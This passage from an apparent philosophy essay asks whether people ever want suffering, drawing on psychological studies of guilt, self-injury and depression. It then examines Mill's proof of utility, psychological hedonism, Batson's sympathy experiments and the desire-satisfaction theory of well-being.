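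Suppose instead that he is still indifferent to the pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy. He observes the pain calmly, like a monk who has learned to detach himself from the heat of burning coals. He does not suffer in the ordinary way, so it makes sense for him to schedule his pain for a Tuesday.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that Indy is not indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences follow a change in how pain feels to him, and the date is a coincidence. The relevant case is a man whose pain feels the same every day but who disregards some of it only because it falls on a Tuesday.

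Chappell suggests a test in which Indy chooses between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will make him feel the suffering in full, if necessary by convincing him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so his detachment will not protect him. If he picks the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks the intense suffering, his choice looks as mad as that of Parfit's man.

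This seems right about Indy, who is unusual but avoids suffering as most people do. Chappell's further conclusion, that real indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational, rests on an intuition that most people share but that someone like Street could reject. Parfit used a similar intuition against the view that all of a person's reasons for acting come from their present desires. On that view, someone with no present desire to avoid agony next week might have no reason to avoid it. The philosopher David Sobel has suggested that the desires the person will have during the agony could supply the reason now. Eden Lin, in a paper presented at LSE, argues that defenders of the view cannot say this without accepting something otherwise implausible.

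No real person is known to be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Real people who seem to seek out suffering usually have reasons that are easier to understand. The useful question is whether they want the suffering for its own sake or only for its other effects.

### Burning legs, sad films and electric shocks

Plenty of people pay for experiences that hurt or upset them, such as running marathons, eating chillies that make their eyes water, and watching films they know will make them cry. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, in *Glad to Be Sad, and Other Examples of Benign Masochism* (2013), suggest that people enjoy some bad feelings because they know the danger is not real. The mouth reacts to a chilli as though it were being burned, and the diner enjoys knowing that it is not. Many people like the burn best when it is just below the most they can stand.

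On the attitude view, the burn of a chilli is not suffering if the diner enjoys it. On the feeling view, it may have the same unpleasant quality as any other burn and so count as suffering, even though the diner would be disappointed by a chilli without it. Wanting the burn would then be a real exception to the desire to avoid suffering, but a small one, since people who like it also like the taste, the excitement and the company, and few would want the burn alone.

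Similarly, people who watch sad films seem to want to be deeply moved, and fictional sadness is one of the best ways to move them. Someone who felt as bad at the end of a film as at a real funeral probably wouldn't recommend it.

A marathon is different, because by the last few miles many runners are suffering on any view and badly want the race to be over. Some want to have run a marathon and would happily do without the pain. For others, the achievement would be worth less if it had been easy, so they want the pain as part of it. If the race were cancelled, they would turn down three hours of equally painful cramp at home.

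For *Just Think* (2014), Timothy Wilson and his colleagues left people alone in a bare room for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave them a mild electric shock. The participants had tried the shock beforehand, and the researchers analysed the 42 who had said they would pay money not to feel it again. Of these, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times.

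This widely reported result involved little suffering, since the shock was unpleasant but mild and lasted only a moment. Boredom is unpleasant too, so people may have been trading one unpleasant experience for another. They may also have been curious about whether the shock was as bad as they remembered, though curiosity cannot account for all 190 presses. The experiment does show that people will sometimes choose an experience they have just said they would pay to avoid. It therefore bears more on the gap between what people say they want and what they do than on whether anyone wants to suffer.

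### Penance, grief and self-injury

In many religions people fast, go without sleep, or make pilgrimages on their knees. Most of them have a purpose beyond the discomfort, such as self-control, closeness to God or forgiveness. According to Buddhist tradition, for example, Siddhartha Gautama, who became the Buddha, nearly starved himself for years, then gave it up because it was not bringing him enlightenment. His reason for stopping suggests that he did not want hunger for its own sake.

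An apparent wish to suffer is harder to explain away when it comes from guilt. Brock Bastian and his colleagues, in *Cleansing the Soul by Hurting the Flesh* (2011), asked some people to write about a time when they had treated someone badly and others about an ordinary encounter. Participants then put a hand in either ice water or warm water for as long as they could. Those who had written about behaving badly kept their hands in the ice water longer than those who wrote about an ordinary encounter, and said that it hurt more. Afterwards they felt less guilty than people who had written about behaving badly but put their hands in warm water.

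If guilty people accept pain because it makes them feel less guilty, the pain is a means to relief, like a trip to the dentist. But a guilty person may not be seeking relief. Suppose a driver has killed a child through carelessness, and someone offers him a pill that would painlessly remove his feelings of guilt. He is appalled, because he does not want to feel better. He thinks he ought to suffer and that it would be unjust for him to get off lightly. His wish to suffer depends on a belief, since he would lose it if he learned that the accident had not been his fault. But unlike the runner and the starving ascetic, he wants the suffering itself, as punishment.

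People who would not give up their grief also seem at first to want suffering. A widow grieving for her husband would probably refuse a pill that made her feel fine about his death. She might say that taking it would be like not having loved him. The philosopher Dan Moller argues in *Love and Death* (2007) that there is something to regret when people recover quickly from a bereavement, because they lose some of their sense of how much the other person mattered. On this account, the widow wants to go on seeing her loss for what it is, and seeing it clearly happens to be painful. If she could keep her love and her memory of him just as vivid without the pain, she might do so, though she might doubt that this is possible. Her grief is part of something she values, and it is hard, even for her, to say whether she wants the pain for its own sake.

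Research mostly suggests that people who injure themselves want relief from distress, even though self-injury looks like the plainest case of wanting to be hurt. David Klonsky's 2007 review of 18 studies found the strongest support for the idea that people injure themselves to manage unbearable emotions. Distress usually comes before the injury and some relief after it, and most people give relief as a reason. A 2018 meta-analysis by Peter Taylor and colleagues found that roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of people who injure themselves do it at least partly to regulate their emotions. Smaller numbers do it to communicate distress to others.

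Most people who injure themselves, then, are trying to suffer less. The relief is usually brief, and shame often follows. Therapists who use dialectical behaviour therapy, which was designed partly for people who harm themselves, teach other ways to get through intense distress. Trials suggest that many patients then injure themselves less, which would be surprising if they had wanted the pain itself.

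Klonsky also found strong support for a second motive, self-punishment. People often have both motives, so someone may injure herself because she hates herself and because it calms her for a while. But if some of these people would refuse to get the same relief in an easier way because they think they deserve to be hurt, they are like the guilty driver. In their case, the belief that they deserve it is often false and often a symptom of illness.

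### Depressed people and sadness

Depressed people may be sad much of the time because they try to feel better and fail. *Sad as a Matter of Choice* (Millgram, Joormann, Huppert and Tamir, 2015) examined whether some of them also try less to feel better, or even aim for sadness. Its three experiments, all with students in Israel, compared people whom an interviewer had diagnosed with depression or dysthymia, a milder and longer-lasting form of depression, with people who had few or no symptoms.

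The first experiment included 31 depressed and 30 non-depressed women. Each woman saw ten sad, ten happy and ten neutral photographs for two seconds each. After each photograph, she could press one key to see it again or another to see a black screen, either for four seconds. She also rated how much she generally wanted to feel sad and happy.

In the second experiment, 33 depressed and 32 non-depressed women listened to short excerpts from six pieces of music and chose one to hear in full. In the third, 61 male and female students learned to change their reaction to a picture by thinking about it differently, a technique called cognitive reappraisal. They then saw three sad and three happy pictures and chose whether to strengthen or weaken their reaction to each.

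| Choice or rating | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sad photographs seen again, out of 10 | 5.43 | 3.62 |
| Happy photographs seen again, out of 10 | 9.67 | 9.86 |
| Wish to feel sad, from 1 to 7 | 2.07 | 1.40 |
| Wish to feel happy, from 1 to 7 | 6.36 | 6.83 |
| Chose sad music | 62% | 24% |
| Chose a stronger reaction to sad pictures | 58% | 33% |
| Chose a stronger reaction to happy pictures | 76% | 78% |

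Depressed students chose sadness more often than the other students in all three experiments. The differences mostly remained when the researchers controlled for the students' mood at the time, so mood does not fully explain them. In the third experiment, the depressed students used reappraisal to change their feelings in the direction they had chosen about as successfully as the others, found it no harder, and tried no less. The more often they chose a stronger reaction to the sad pictures, the sadder they felt afterwards.

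But the table does not show people who want to be sad instead of happy. The depressed women rated their wish for happiness at 6.36 out of 7 and their wish for sadness at 2.07, and they asked to see nearly every happy photograph again. The gap of 1.81 sad photographs is also only modest evidence, since chance would produce one at least as large about 4% of the time if the groups did not differ. And a woman may ask to see a sad photograph again without wanting to be sad, because she is curious, feels sorry for the person in it, or prefers a picture to a black screen. Both groups asked to see about eight of the ten neutral photographs again, which suggests that the black screen was not very appealing.

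The music result is the most striking, because the women could choose only one piece and most of the depressed women chose a sad one. But one of the two happy pieces was Offenbach's "Infernal Galop", the can-can tune, and one of the sad ones was Samuel Barber's "Adagio for Strings". Someone in a low mood could find the can-can unbearable without wanting to be sad.

Later research supports this more ordinary explanation. Millgram, Huppert and Tamir (2020), in *Emotion Goals in Psychopathology*, report that Yoon and colleagues (2020) repeated the music experiment and varied how energetic the pieces were. Depressed participants were more likely than others to choose low-energy sad music, but not high-energy sad music. When Yoon's team asked them why, they tended to say that the music was relaxing, soothing or calming. Someone who chooses sad music to calm down is trying to feel better, and the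 sadness is a side effect.

The third experiment is the best evidence that some depressed students seek sadness, because a preference for calm does not explain why they tried to feel *more* strongly about sad pictures. The effect was small in absolute terms. Each student saw three sad pictures, and depressed students chose a stronger reaction to 58% of them, or about 1.7 pictures on average, compared with 33%, or about one picture, for non-depressed students.

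In *Choosing to Avoid the Positive*, Millgram, Mizrahi Lakan and colleagues (2023) asked 38 people with major depression and 39 people with no history of mental illness to recall pleasant events, such as a time when they felt loved, and unpleasant ones, such as a time when they felt lonely. After each memory, participants chose either to dwell on it for a minute or to distract themselves by thinking of something neutral. Depressed people distracted themselves from pleasant memories about 51% of the time, compared with 31% for the others, and doing so made them feel worse. There was no real difference between the groups for unpleasant memories.

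In a second round, the researchers told everyone to choose whatever would make them feel best. The depressed participants now turned away from pleasant memories only 21% of the time, almost the same as the 22% for everyone else, so they knew how to feel better. It seems more likely that in the first round they were not trying as hard to feel good, or were acting out of habit, than that happy memories hurt by reminding them of what they had lost. If the memories had hurt, they should have kept avoiding them when they were trying to feel good. Everyone did the two rounds in the same order, so practice may also have made some difference.

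The same researchers then sent 58 depressed and 62 healthy people four short questionnaires a day for ten days. On a scale from 1 to 9, depressed people rated their wish to feel sad or anxious at 1.48, compared with 1.21 for healthy people, both very close to "not at all". They rated their wish to feel happy or calm at 5.81, compared with 6.35 for healthy people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across both groups, people reported at least some wish to feel happy or calm in 96% of the questionnaires, and to feel sad or anxious in 23%.

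Even a slightly weaker wish to be happy could matter over time. The 2020 review describes a study that followed depressed and healthy people through a stressful exam period. Depressed people with a weaker wish to feel happy tried less often to reduce their bad feelings during the exams, and their symptoms were worse. This does not prove that the weaker wish caused the symptoms, because more severe depression might produce both.

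All of these participants were well enough to take part in research, and most were university students. Someone too depressed to get out of bed may want happiness much less than they did, or may want to die. But the available evidence suggests that the typical depressed person wants to be happy almost as much as other people do, wants to be sad slightly more than others do, and does not always act on the wish to be happy.

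### Familiar moods and undeserved ones

The psychologist Joanne Wood and her colleagues found that people with low self-esteem were less motivated than others to get out of a sad mood. Millgram and colleagues think that two of the reasons Wood's team gave for this in 2009 may also apply to depressed people.

One reason is familiarity. People with low self-esteem are used to sadness, and people tend to seek out experiences that confirm their picture of themselves, even a bad one. A man who has always thought of himself as gloomy may find a cheerful mood faintly embarrassing because it doesn't feel like his own. He wants to feel like himself, and would presumably be glad to do so while cheerful if he could imagine it.

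The other reason is that people with low self-esteem often believe they deserve to feel bad. Like the guilty driver, they do not expect sadness to lead to anything better, but they may have done nothing wrong and simply think badly of themselves. In most cases, the belief probably makes them less willing to cheer themselves up but does not lead them to seek new suffering. Wood's finding is about this weaker wish for relief, which is much more common than a wish for pain.

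Some people may not pursue happiness because they no longer believe they can feel any different. To an observer, they can look just like people who do not want it.

### People who are wary of happiness

Some people avoid happiness because they think it will have bad consequences. Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers reviewed research on this in *Aversion to Happiness Across Cultures* (2014) and grouped the reasons people give into four beliefs.

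1. Being happy makes it more likely that something bad will happen to you.
2. Being happy makes you a worse person.
3. Showing happiness is bad for you and for others.
4. Pursuing happiness is bad for you and for others.

Someone who thinks good fortune tempts fate will try not to be too happy because she fears being very unhappy later. She is trying to avoid suffering, and if she is wrong about fate, she gives up happiness for nothing. People who keep their happiness to themselves may be worried about envy, or about hurting someone who is having a hard time. A woman who has just become pregnant may hide her delight from a friend who cannot have children, but she is still delighted.

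The belief that happiness makes a person worse is a moral one. On Ifaluk, an island in Micronesia, the anthropologist Catherine Lutz found that people associated happiness with showing off and neglecting one's duties. Ifaluk parents who discouraged high spirits in their children were trying to raise considerate adults. Objections to the pursuit of happiness can be moral or practical. Krys and colleagues mention the Buddhist idea that people who endlessly chase happiness will neglect others, which harms both themselves and everyone else. People who accept this might refuse to pursue happiness and still hope to be happy.

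All four beliefs are that happiness has bad consequences, for the happy person or for somebody else, and none implies that feeling good is bad in itself. People who hold them could therefore want happiness for its own sake and still turn it down, just as Korva could give up meat she enjoyed. If they came to think the bad consequences were imaginary, we would expect most of them to accept the happiness. Researchers could test this by asking people how happy they would want to be if nothing bad would come of it.

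### The exceptions that remain

The clearest remaining exceptions are people who want to suffer because they believe they deserve it. Some of them are guilty of something, but many, especially among the depressed, are not. Others may have lost all interest in happiness, and the experiments with depressed students could easily have missed them. Nobody has counted either group. If those students are typical, such people are a minority even among the depressed, and their percentage in the general population is probably small. In a large country, even half a per cent would be hundreds of thousands of people, so it is safer to claim that almost everyone wants some happiness and little suffering than that everyone does.

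People who want to be punished, however, still think that suffering is bad for them. Punishment has to be bad for the person who receives it, or it would not be punishment. If the guilty driver discovered that he had come to enjoy his misery, he would feel that he was getting away with something and look for another penalty. Likewise, a person who thinks that she does not deserve to be happy must think of happiness as a benefit, one that should go to somebody better.

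## Does wanting happiness show that it is good? Mill's proof

Philosophers and religious teachers have long said that everyone wants to be happy, and many of them drew important conclusions from this. Aristotle observed that ordinary and cultivated people alike call the highest good *eudaimonia* and disagree only about what it consists of. Augustine, a North African bishop who died in 430, imagined two men, one who wants to join the army and one who doesn't. Both would say at once that they want to be happy, and Augustine thought each had made his choice for that reason. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious writer, also used the example of going to war, and added that even people who hang themselves are seeking happiness.

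Pascal's version is so broad that it is hard to see what could count as evidence against it. If the soldier, the man who stays at home and the man who hangs himself are all seeking happiness, then "seeking happiness" means little more than doing what seems best at the time.

Buddhist writers cited the universal desire for happiness as a reason to treat others well. The *Dhammapada*, an early collection of the Buddha's sayings, condemns violence because all beings fear it and want happiness. Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, asked what was so special about him that he should pursue only his own happiness, when everyone else wanted theirs just as much. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant called happiness the one end that we can assume every human being has by nature. But he refused to base morality on it, partly because making people happy is quite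 different from making them good.

Friedrich Nietzsche denied the claim itself. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), he joked that only the English strive for pleasure, presumably meaning utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill. He thought that people want to grow stronger and overcome resistance, that pleasure is a by-product, and that they will even seek out suffering if they see a meaning in it. The marathon runner who would not value an easy race fits this description well. As a claim about everybody, Nietzsche's view is an exaggeration, since nearly all survey respondents favour at least some happiness.

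### Mill's argument

The best-known attempt to argue that happiness is good because people want it is in the fourth chapter of Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Utilitarians hold that the test of right conduct is whether it promotes the general happiness. Mill admits that nobody can prove this principle in the ordinary sense, because a first principle cannot be deduced from anything more basic. But in the opening chapter he says that "proof" also has a broader meaning, which covers any considerations that could lead a reasonable person to accept or reject a view.

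1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it.
2. Each person desires their own happiness, so far as they believe they can attain it.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons".
4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and things that have become parts of their happiness.
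5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of all human conduct.

In step 3, Mill claims only that happiness is one good thing. He needs step 4 to show that it is the only one. The qualification in step 2 also matters, because people who believe happiness is out of their reach might not desire it.

### "Desirable" and "visible"

In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore ridiculed step 1. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, just as "detestable" describes what people ought to detest, whether or not they do. People can desire bad things, so desiring something does not show that it is worth desiring. Moore thought that Mill had confused "worth desiring" with "able to be desired".

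Moore also accused Mill of what he called the naturalistic fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore held that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse in other terms, so it is a mistake to define it as something science could study, such as what people desire. If "I ought to desire this" meant only "I do desire this", Mill would be telling us only that we desire what we desire.

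But Mill calls desire the only *evidence* of what is desirable. He does not say that "desirable" means "desired". On the most sympathetic reading of the passage, given in Sayre-McCord's *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility* (2001), desiring something is a bit like seeing it as good. If a tomato looks red to me, I have evidence that it is red, though odd light could mislead me and "red" does not mean "looks red to me". Likewise, wanting something gives me some evidence that it is good, though I could be wrong and "good" does not mean "wanted by me".

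Other defenders of Mill have read him more modestly. They think he points to what people desire only to show that people *can* desire happiness, since it would be pointless to say that they ought to desire something they cannot. Sayre-McCord objects that this reading gives Mill no positive reason to think that happiness is good, because happiness would simply be the last candidate left.

Reading desire as evidence answers Moore's point about words but leaves the harder question of how reliable that evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* objects that people often want things that are not good for them, and that Mill must think so too. Sight can also mislead us, but we can check it by moving closer, turning on a light or asking somebody else to look. The nearest equivalent check on a desire is to get the thing and see whether we still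 think it was worth wanting. Plenty of people get a promotion and find that it was not what they had hoped for. Few people who have been happy look back and conclude that there was nothing good about it, so happiness does better on this test than most things people want.

### From each person to everyone

Critics have been at least as hard on step 3. If each of eight runners wants to win a race, it does not follow that the eight together want all eight to win, or that any of them wants the others to. Mill seems to make the same kind of jump when he moves from each person's happiness to the general happiness. The philosopher F. H. Bradley, whom Sayre-McCord quotes, offered Mill's disciples a choice between two readings. Mill meant either that everybody desires their own pleasure because they desire their own pleasure, which is trivial, or that everybody desires everybody else's pleasure because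 they desire their own, which is plainly invalid.

Mill answered a reader's question about this sentence in a June 1868 letter to Henry Jones (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVI*). He says he meant only that if A's happiness is good, and so are B's and C's, then the sum of them all must be good too. He did not mean that one person's happiness is a good for everybody else, although he thought it would be in a good state of society.

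This answers Bradley's dilemma, because Mill is adding up goods and nobody has to desire the total. But it exposes a different gap. In step 3, A's happiness is a good *to A*, while in the letter it is *a good*. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out that egoists can refuse to move from the first claim to the second. They can say that they ought to pursue their own happiness, and perhaps that other people ought to pursue theirs, without admitting that happiness is good from everyone's point of view.

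Sayre-McCord suggests Mill may have taken for granted that when I want happiness, it looks good to me whoever has it. I might want a slice of cake because the cake looks good, in which case anyone who got it would be getting something good. Or only my having the cake might look good to me. If happiness is like the cake in the first case, my desire is evidence that happiness is good in anybody's life. Even Moore would have agreed. He argued in *Principia Ethica* that "good for me" makes no sense as a separate kind of goodness, because it can mean only that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, and left out what is special about well-being, which is that it is good for someone.

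Philosophers still disagree about how Mill's proof is meant to work. In *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, Elijah Millgram (2000) finds the argument tight but "deeply incoherent". According to Sayre-McCord, Millgram interprets Mill as relying on the hope that people will one day desire the general happiness.

This dispute matters less for what makes a life go well than it does for morality. Someone who rejects Mill's step from each person's happiness to the general happiness can still accept that each person's happiness is good for that person. Even if Mill's whole argument succeeded, it would not establish utilitarianism, since we could agree that happiness is the only good thing and still think it wrong to lie or steal to produce more of it.

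### Virtue, money and the parts of happiness

Step 4 looks false because, as Mill grants, people want virtue for its own sake, "no less really than pleasure", and some people want money, power and fame in the same way. He explains that these things start out as means. People originally wanted money only for what it would buy, but they came to associate it with those things, until some wanted it for itself. A miser's wish to own money can keep growing while his wish to spend it fades. Having money makes him happy and lacking it makes him miserable, so Mill concludes that money has become part of his happiness, as music is for someone who loves music. Virtue can become part of someone's happiness in the same way, and Mill thought people should cultivate the love of it as strongly as they can, because it does so much good to others.

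Moore thought Mill's claim that money can be part of happiness was nonsense. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are physical objects, so they cannot be part of anybody's pleasant feelings. If Mill can say that they are, Moore wrote, he might as well say that a cab-horse is the same thing as St Paul's Cathedral. In Moore's view, Mill had noticed that people want money as an end, remembered calling it only a means, and covered up the problem by calling a means to happiness a part of it.

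Mill can reasonably reply that music is not a feeling either, but *enjoying* music is pleasant, and that enjoyment is part of a music lover's happiness. In the same way, the miser's happiness could include his enjoyment of owning money. But the miser seems to want more than the enjoyment. Suppose a thief swaps his coins for perfect counterfeits, and he goes on counting them every night with the same delight. If he wanted only the enjoyment, he would have lost nothing he cared about, but if he learned of the swap, he would surely say that he had.

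Mill could instead stretch the word "happiness" to include whatever a person cares about for its own sake, so that the real coins count. Step 4 would then have no possible exceptions. But it would mean only that people want the various things they want, and that we may call all of those things together their happiness. It would no longer imply that people want only pleasure. This view is much closer to the preference-satisfaction theory than to hedonism.

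Mill also considers people who do things that give them no pleasure. A man who has visited his mother every Sunday for thirty years may go this Sunday without wanting to or expecting to enjoy it. Mill agrees that this happens and explains it as habit, which begins in desire and then continues without it. He adds that doing something from habit is no evidence that it is good.

### Whether pleasure is all that anyone wants

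Once we set aside the stretched sense of happiness, step 4 depends on psychological hedonism. Bentham seems to have believed this, writing that nature has placed us under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". Psychological hedonism need not mean that people are selfish in the ordinary sense, because someone might get most of their pleasure from helping others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, Mill rejected Bentham's view that people are driven by narrow self-interest and thought that sympathy was part of human nature. But Mill also says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same fact, and that anyone who examines themselves honestly will agree.

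Moore examined his own desire for a glass of port and came to a different conclusion. The thought of drinking it gives him a little pleasure now, and that pleasure may help to cause his desire, but he wants the port itself. Borrowing a phrase from Bradley, he says that hedonists confuse "a pleasant thought" with "the thought of a pleasure". Even if a pleasant thought helped to cause every desire, it would not follow that every desire is *for* pleasure.

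This is a good distinction, and it explains why the hedonist view is so tempting. Moore's further argument is weaker. He says that if he wanted only pleasure, nothing would lead him to choose port over wormwood, which is bitter. But someone who wants only to get to London still has to think about trains, and need not want a train ride for its own sake.

The English clergyman Joseph Butler made a stronger argument in 1726. In *Five Sermons*, he separates the general desire for one's own happiness, which he calls self-love, from particular appetites and passions for things outside oneself. He argues that without those particular desires, self-love would have little to enjoy. For example, in the text reproduced by Project Canterbury, he says that eating food would be no more enjoyable than swallowing a stone if we had no more appetite for one than for the other.

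The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who thought that Butler had refuted the hedonist theory of motives, refined Butler's account in *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930). Strictly speaking, Broad says, a hungry man wants to eat the bread, which is a state of affairs and not a thing. The argument against the hedonist theory is clearest for pleasures that depend on caring how something turns out. A football supporter is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win, while her husband, who does not care, feels nothing. Her delight depends on a desire she already had, so that desire cannot have been for the delight. The same is true of the pleasure of hearing that a friend has recovered from an illness.

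Butler's argument does not cover every pleasure, since a warm bath or the smell of jasmine can please someone who had no desire for it beforehand. The philosopher Elliott Sober also points out that even when the desire comes first, a person may have acquired it for the sake of pleasure. A newcomer to a town may notice that the football supporters are having a good time, and start supporting the team in order to have a good time too. His pleasure now depends on wanting the team to win, but he acquired that want for the sake of pleasure. So Butler shows that hedonists cannot support their theory merely by pointing out that people enjoy getting what they want, but he does not show that the theory is false.

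### Batson's experiments on sympathy

The American psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the matter by experiment. If people help others only to make themselves feel better, they should stop helping when there is an easier way to feel better. In 1981, Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine receive what looked like electric shocks, which she appeared to find very hard to bear. The researchers then asked each student whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. Elaine was an actress on videotape, and nobody received a shock.

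The researchers led half the students to believe that they would have to keep watching if they refused, and the other half to believe that they could leave. They also led half of each group to think that Elaine's interests and values were much like their own, which was meant to make them more sympathetic to her.

| Agreed to take Elaine's place | Thought Elaine was unlike them | Thought Elaine was like them |
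|---|---|---|
| Could leave | 2 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Had to keep watching | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The students who thought Elaine was unlike them behaved as a hedonist would predict. Most helped if they had to keep watching her, and most left if they could. Nearly all of those who thought she was like them offered to help even when they could leave, so they were probably not just trying to escape an unpleasant sight.

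They might have had other selfish reasons, such as avoiding guilt or wanting to feel proud of themselves. Batson spent years testing such explanations one at a time. In a 1988 experiment, people who felt sympathy for someone were pleased to learn that her trouble was over whether or not they had helped to end it, so they did not just want to feel proud of having helped. People who leave might also expect the memory of what they saw to keep troubling them. Eric Stocks and his colleagues (2009) therefore told some participants that a memory technique would soon make them forget about a person in need. Those who felt sympathy offered help about as readily as sympathetic participants who expected to remember.

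The experiments were small and used students. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues also argued in 1997 that people help those they sympathise with because they come to see them as partly themselves, though Batson disputed this. A hedonist can always propose another hidden reward, but each one needs its own evidence, and the simple explanation, that the students wanted Elaine to stop suffering, fits all of these results.

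Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), add a reason to expect people to have such wants. A father who wants his baby to be well will look after her more reliably than one who wants only his own pleasure and looks after her because her crying upsets him. The second father will neglect her whenever he finds an easier way to stop being upset, such as going out of earshot. Natural selection should favour the more reliable motive, or both together. This argument is only about what is likely, and a strong enough dislike of crying might work nearly as well. But along with Batson's results, and the surveys in which parents valued their children's health far above their own happiness, it makes psychological hedonism hard to believe.

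If psychological hedonism is false, then step 4 is false, and Mill's own rule counts against his conclusion. He says that desire is the only evidence that anything is desirable. People desire their children's health, honest work and the truth for their own sake, so by that rule there is evidence that these are good as well. The proof then supports only the claim that happiness is one good among several.

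### What near-universal wanting can prove

The argument that happiness must be good because everyone wants it is much older than Mill. According to Aristotle, the astronomer Eudoxus thought that pleasure was the good because all creatures, rational or not, pursue it. Some people objected that what every creature pursues need not be good. Aristotle sided with Eudoxus on this point and said that anyone who rejects what everyone believes will hardly have anything more convincing to say.

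Agreement is often good evidence. If fifty people who have never met all report a bridge on a certain river, there is very probably a bridge. But this works because they would be unlikely to say so if there were no bridge. The same condition applies to wanting, and probability theory gives an exact way to state it:

odds that happiness is good, after the evidence = odds before × (chance that nearly everyone would want it if it were good ÷ chance that nearly everyone would want it if it were not).

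Suppose someone starts with even odds that happiness is good. Suppose also that people would certainly want happiness if it were good, but would have only a one-in-four chance of wanting it if it were not. Finding that nearly everyone wants it should then raise the odds that it is good to four to one. If people would be certain to want it either way, the finding should not change the odds.

Evolution gives a reason to think that people would want happiness whether or not it is good. Animals that enjoyed eating and mating, and hated injury, left more descendants than animals that did not, and we inherited their likes and dislikes. People nearly everywhere also want revenge on those who wrong them, but hardly anyone takes this as a sign that revenge is good. And because the desire for happiness has a shared origin, eight billion people wanting it does not amount to eight billion independent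 pieces of evidence that it is good. If that origin has misled us about what is good, it has misled all of us.

Sharon Street, the philosopher who defended indifference to future Tuesdays, turned this idea into a general argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against the view that some things are good independently of what anyone wants or thinks. If evolution shaped our values without regard to facts about what is good, our values would match those facts only by a remarkable coincidence. If evolution shaped our values to match the facts, we need to explain how recognizing them helped our ancestors survive. It is simpler to suppose that people who valued their children and avoided injury had more surviving children, whatever the truth about value.

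Defenders of hedonism reply that we do not have to infer that pain is bad from the fact that people avoid it. A woman with a toothache knows what the pain is like, and its badness seems to be part of what she knows. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that looking inward at our own pleasure is reliable, much as it is when we notice that yellow looks brighter than navy blue, and that we have nothing so reliable for other claims about value. It is hard to see how an evolutionary explanation of why a rotten tooth hurts could make the ache any less bad for the woman who has it, even if evolution could perhaps have made a rotten tooth feel delightful.

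The reply is good, but how good depends on what unpleasantness is. If her toothache is unpleasant because she wants it to stop, then what she notices when she looks inward is partly that desire, which evolution may have given her whether or not the ache is bad. Street makes a similar point about pain. If unpleasantness is instead a quality of the feeling itself, she is directly aware of it. It is a further claim that a feeling with that quality is bad for her, but very few people could doubt that claim while they had a toothache.

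Direct experience is therefore better evidence than any amount of agreement that happiness is good for people and suffering is bad for them. The case is stronger for suffering, because it is easier to doubt that a mild pleasure is good for anyone than to doubt that agony is bad. But noticing that pleasure feels good does not show that pleasure is the only good thing, and it does not support the claim that life satisfaction is good, because life satisfaction is a judgement rather than a feeling.

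Someone who holds that happiness is good for people *because* they want it does not need any of this. On this view, it does not matter whether the want came from evolution, upbringing or advertising, and Street's argument does not apply, since it is aimed at goods that do not depend on our wants. But the view also implies that happiness would be good for people only as long as they kept wanting it.

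## The theory that a good life is getting what you want

If happiness is good for people because they want it, then other things they want, such as loyal friends, honest work and healthy children, should be good for them too. The preference-satisfaction theory extends this idea to whatever a person wants. In its simplest form, which Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what you want is good in itself for you, not getting it is bad in itself for you, and both matter more when the desire is stronger.

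### Adding up desires

A desire is fulfilled when what the person wants happens, even if they never find out. If the villagers had read Marta's history but been too shy to tell her, her strongest desire would have been fulfilled, although she would have died disappointed.

Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, turns the simple theory into a sum. Each desire has a strength, which may vary, and the person holds it for a certain time. A fulfilled desire adds its average strength multiplied by its duration, and a frustrated desire subtracts the same product:

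well-being = Σ (strength × duration of each fulfilled desire) − Σ (strength × duration of each frustrated desire).

The sum can cover a whole life or any part of one. Theorists disagree about whether it matters how long a desire lasts, but we can ignore this when we compare lives in which someone has the same desires for the same length of time. We then subtract the total strength of the frustrated desires from the total strength of the fulfilled ones.

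Suppose that Ana, the invented survey respondent from earlier, wants three things for their own sake throughout her adult life: to be cheerful, to have a loyal friend, and to have written a good book. In life A she is cheerful, but her friend mocks her behind her back, and her book is bad, though everyone she knows praises it. In life B her friend is loyal and her book is good, but she is often low.

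| What Ana wants | Strength | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be cheerful | 4 | +4 | −4 |
| To have a loyal friend | 5 | −5 | +5 |
| To have written a good book | 3 | −3 | +3 |
| Total | | −4 | +4 |

A hedonist would say life A is better, because Ana feels better in it and never learns the truth. On the preference-satisfaction theory, life B is better, but that result depends on how much Ana cares about each thing. If her desire to be cheerful had a strength of 9, life A would score +1 and life B −1. On this theory, someone who cares more about feeling good than about everything else combined does best by feeling good.

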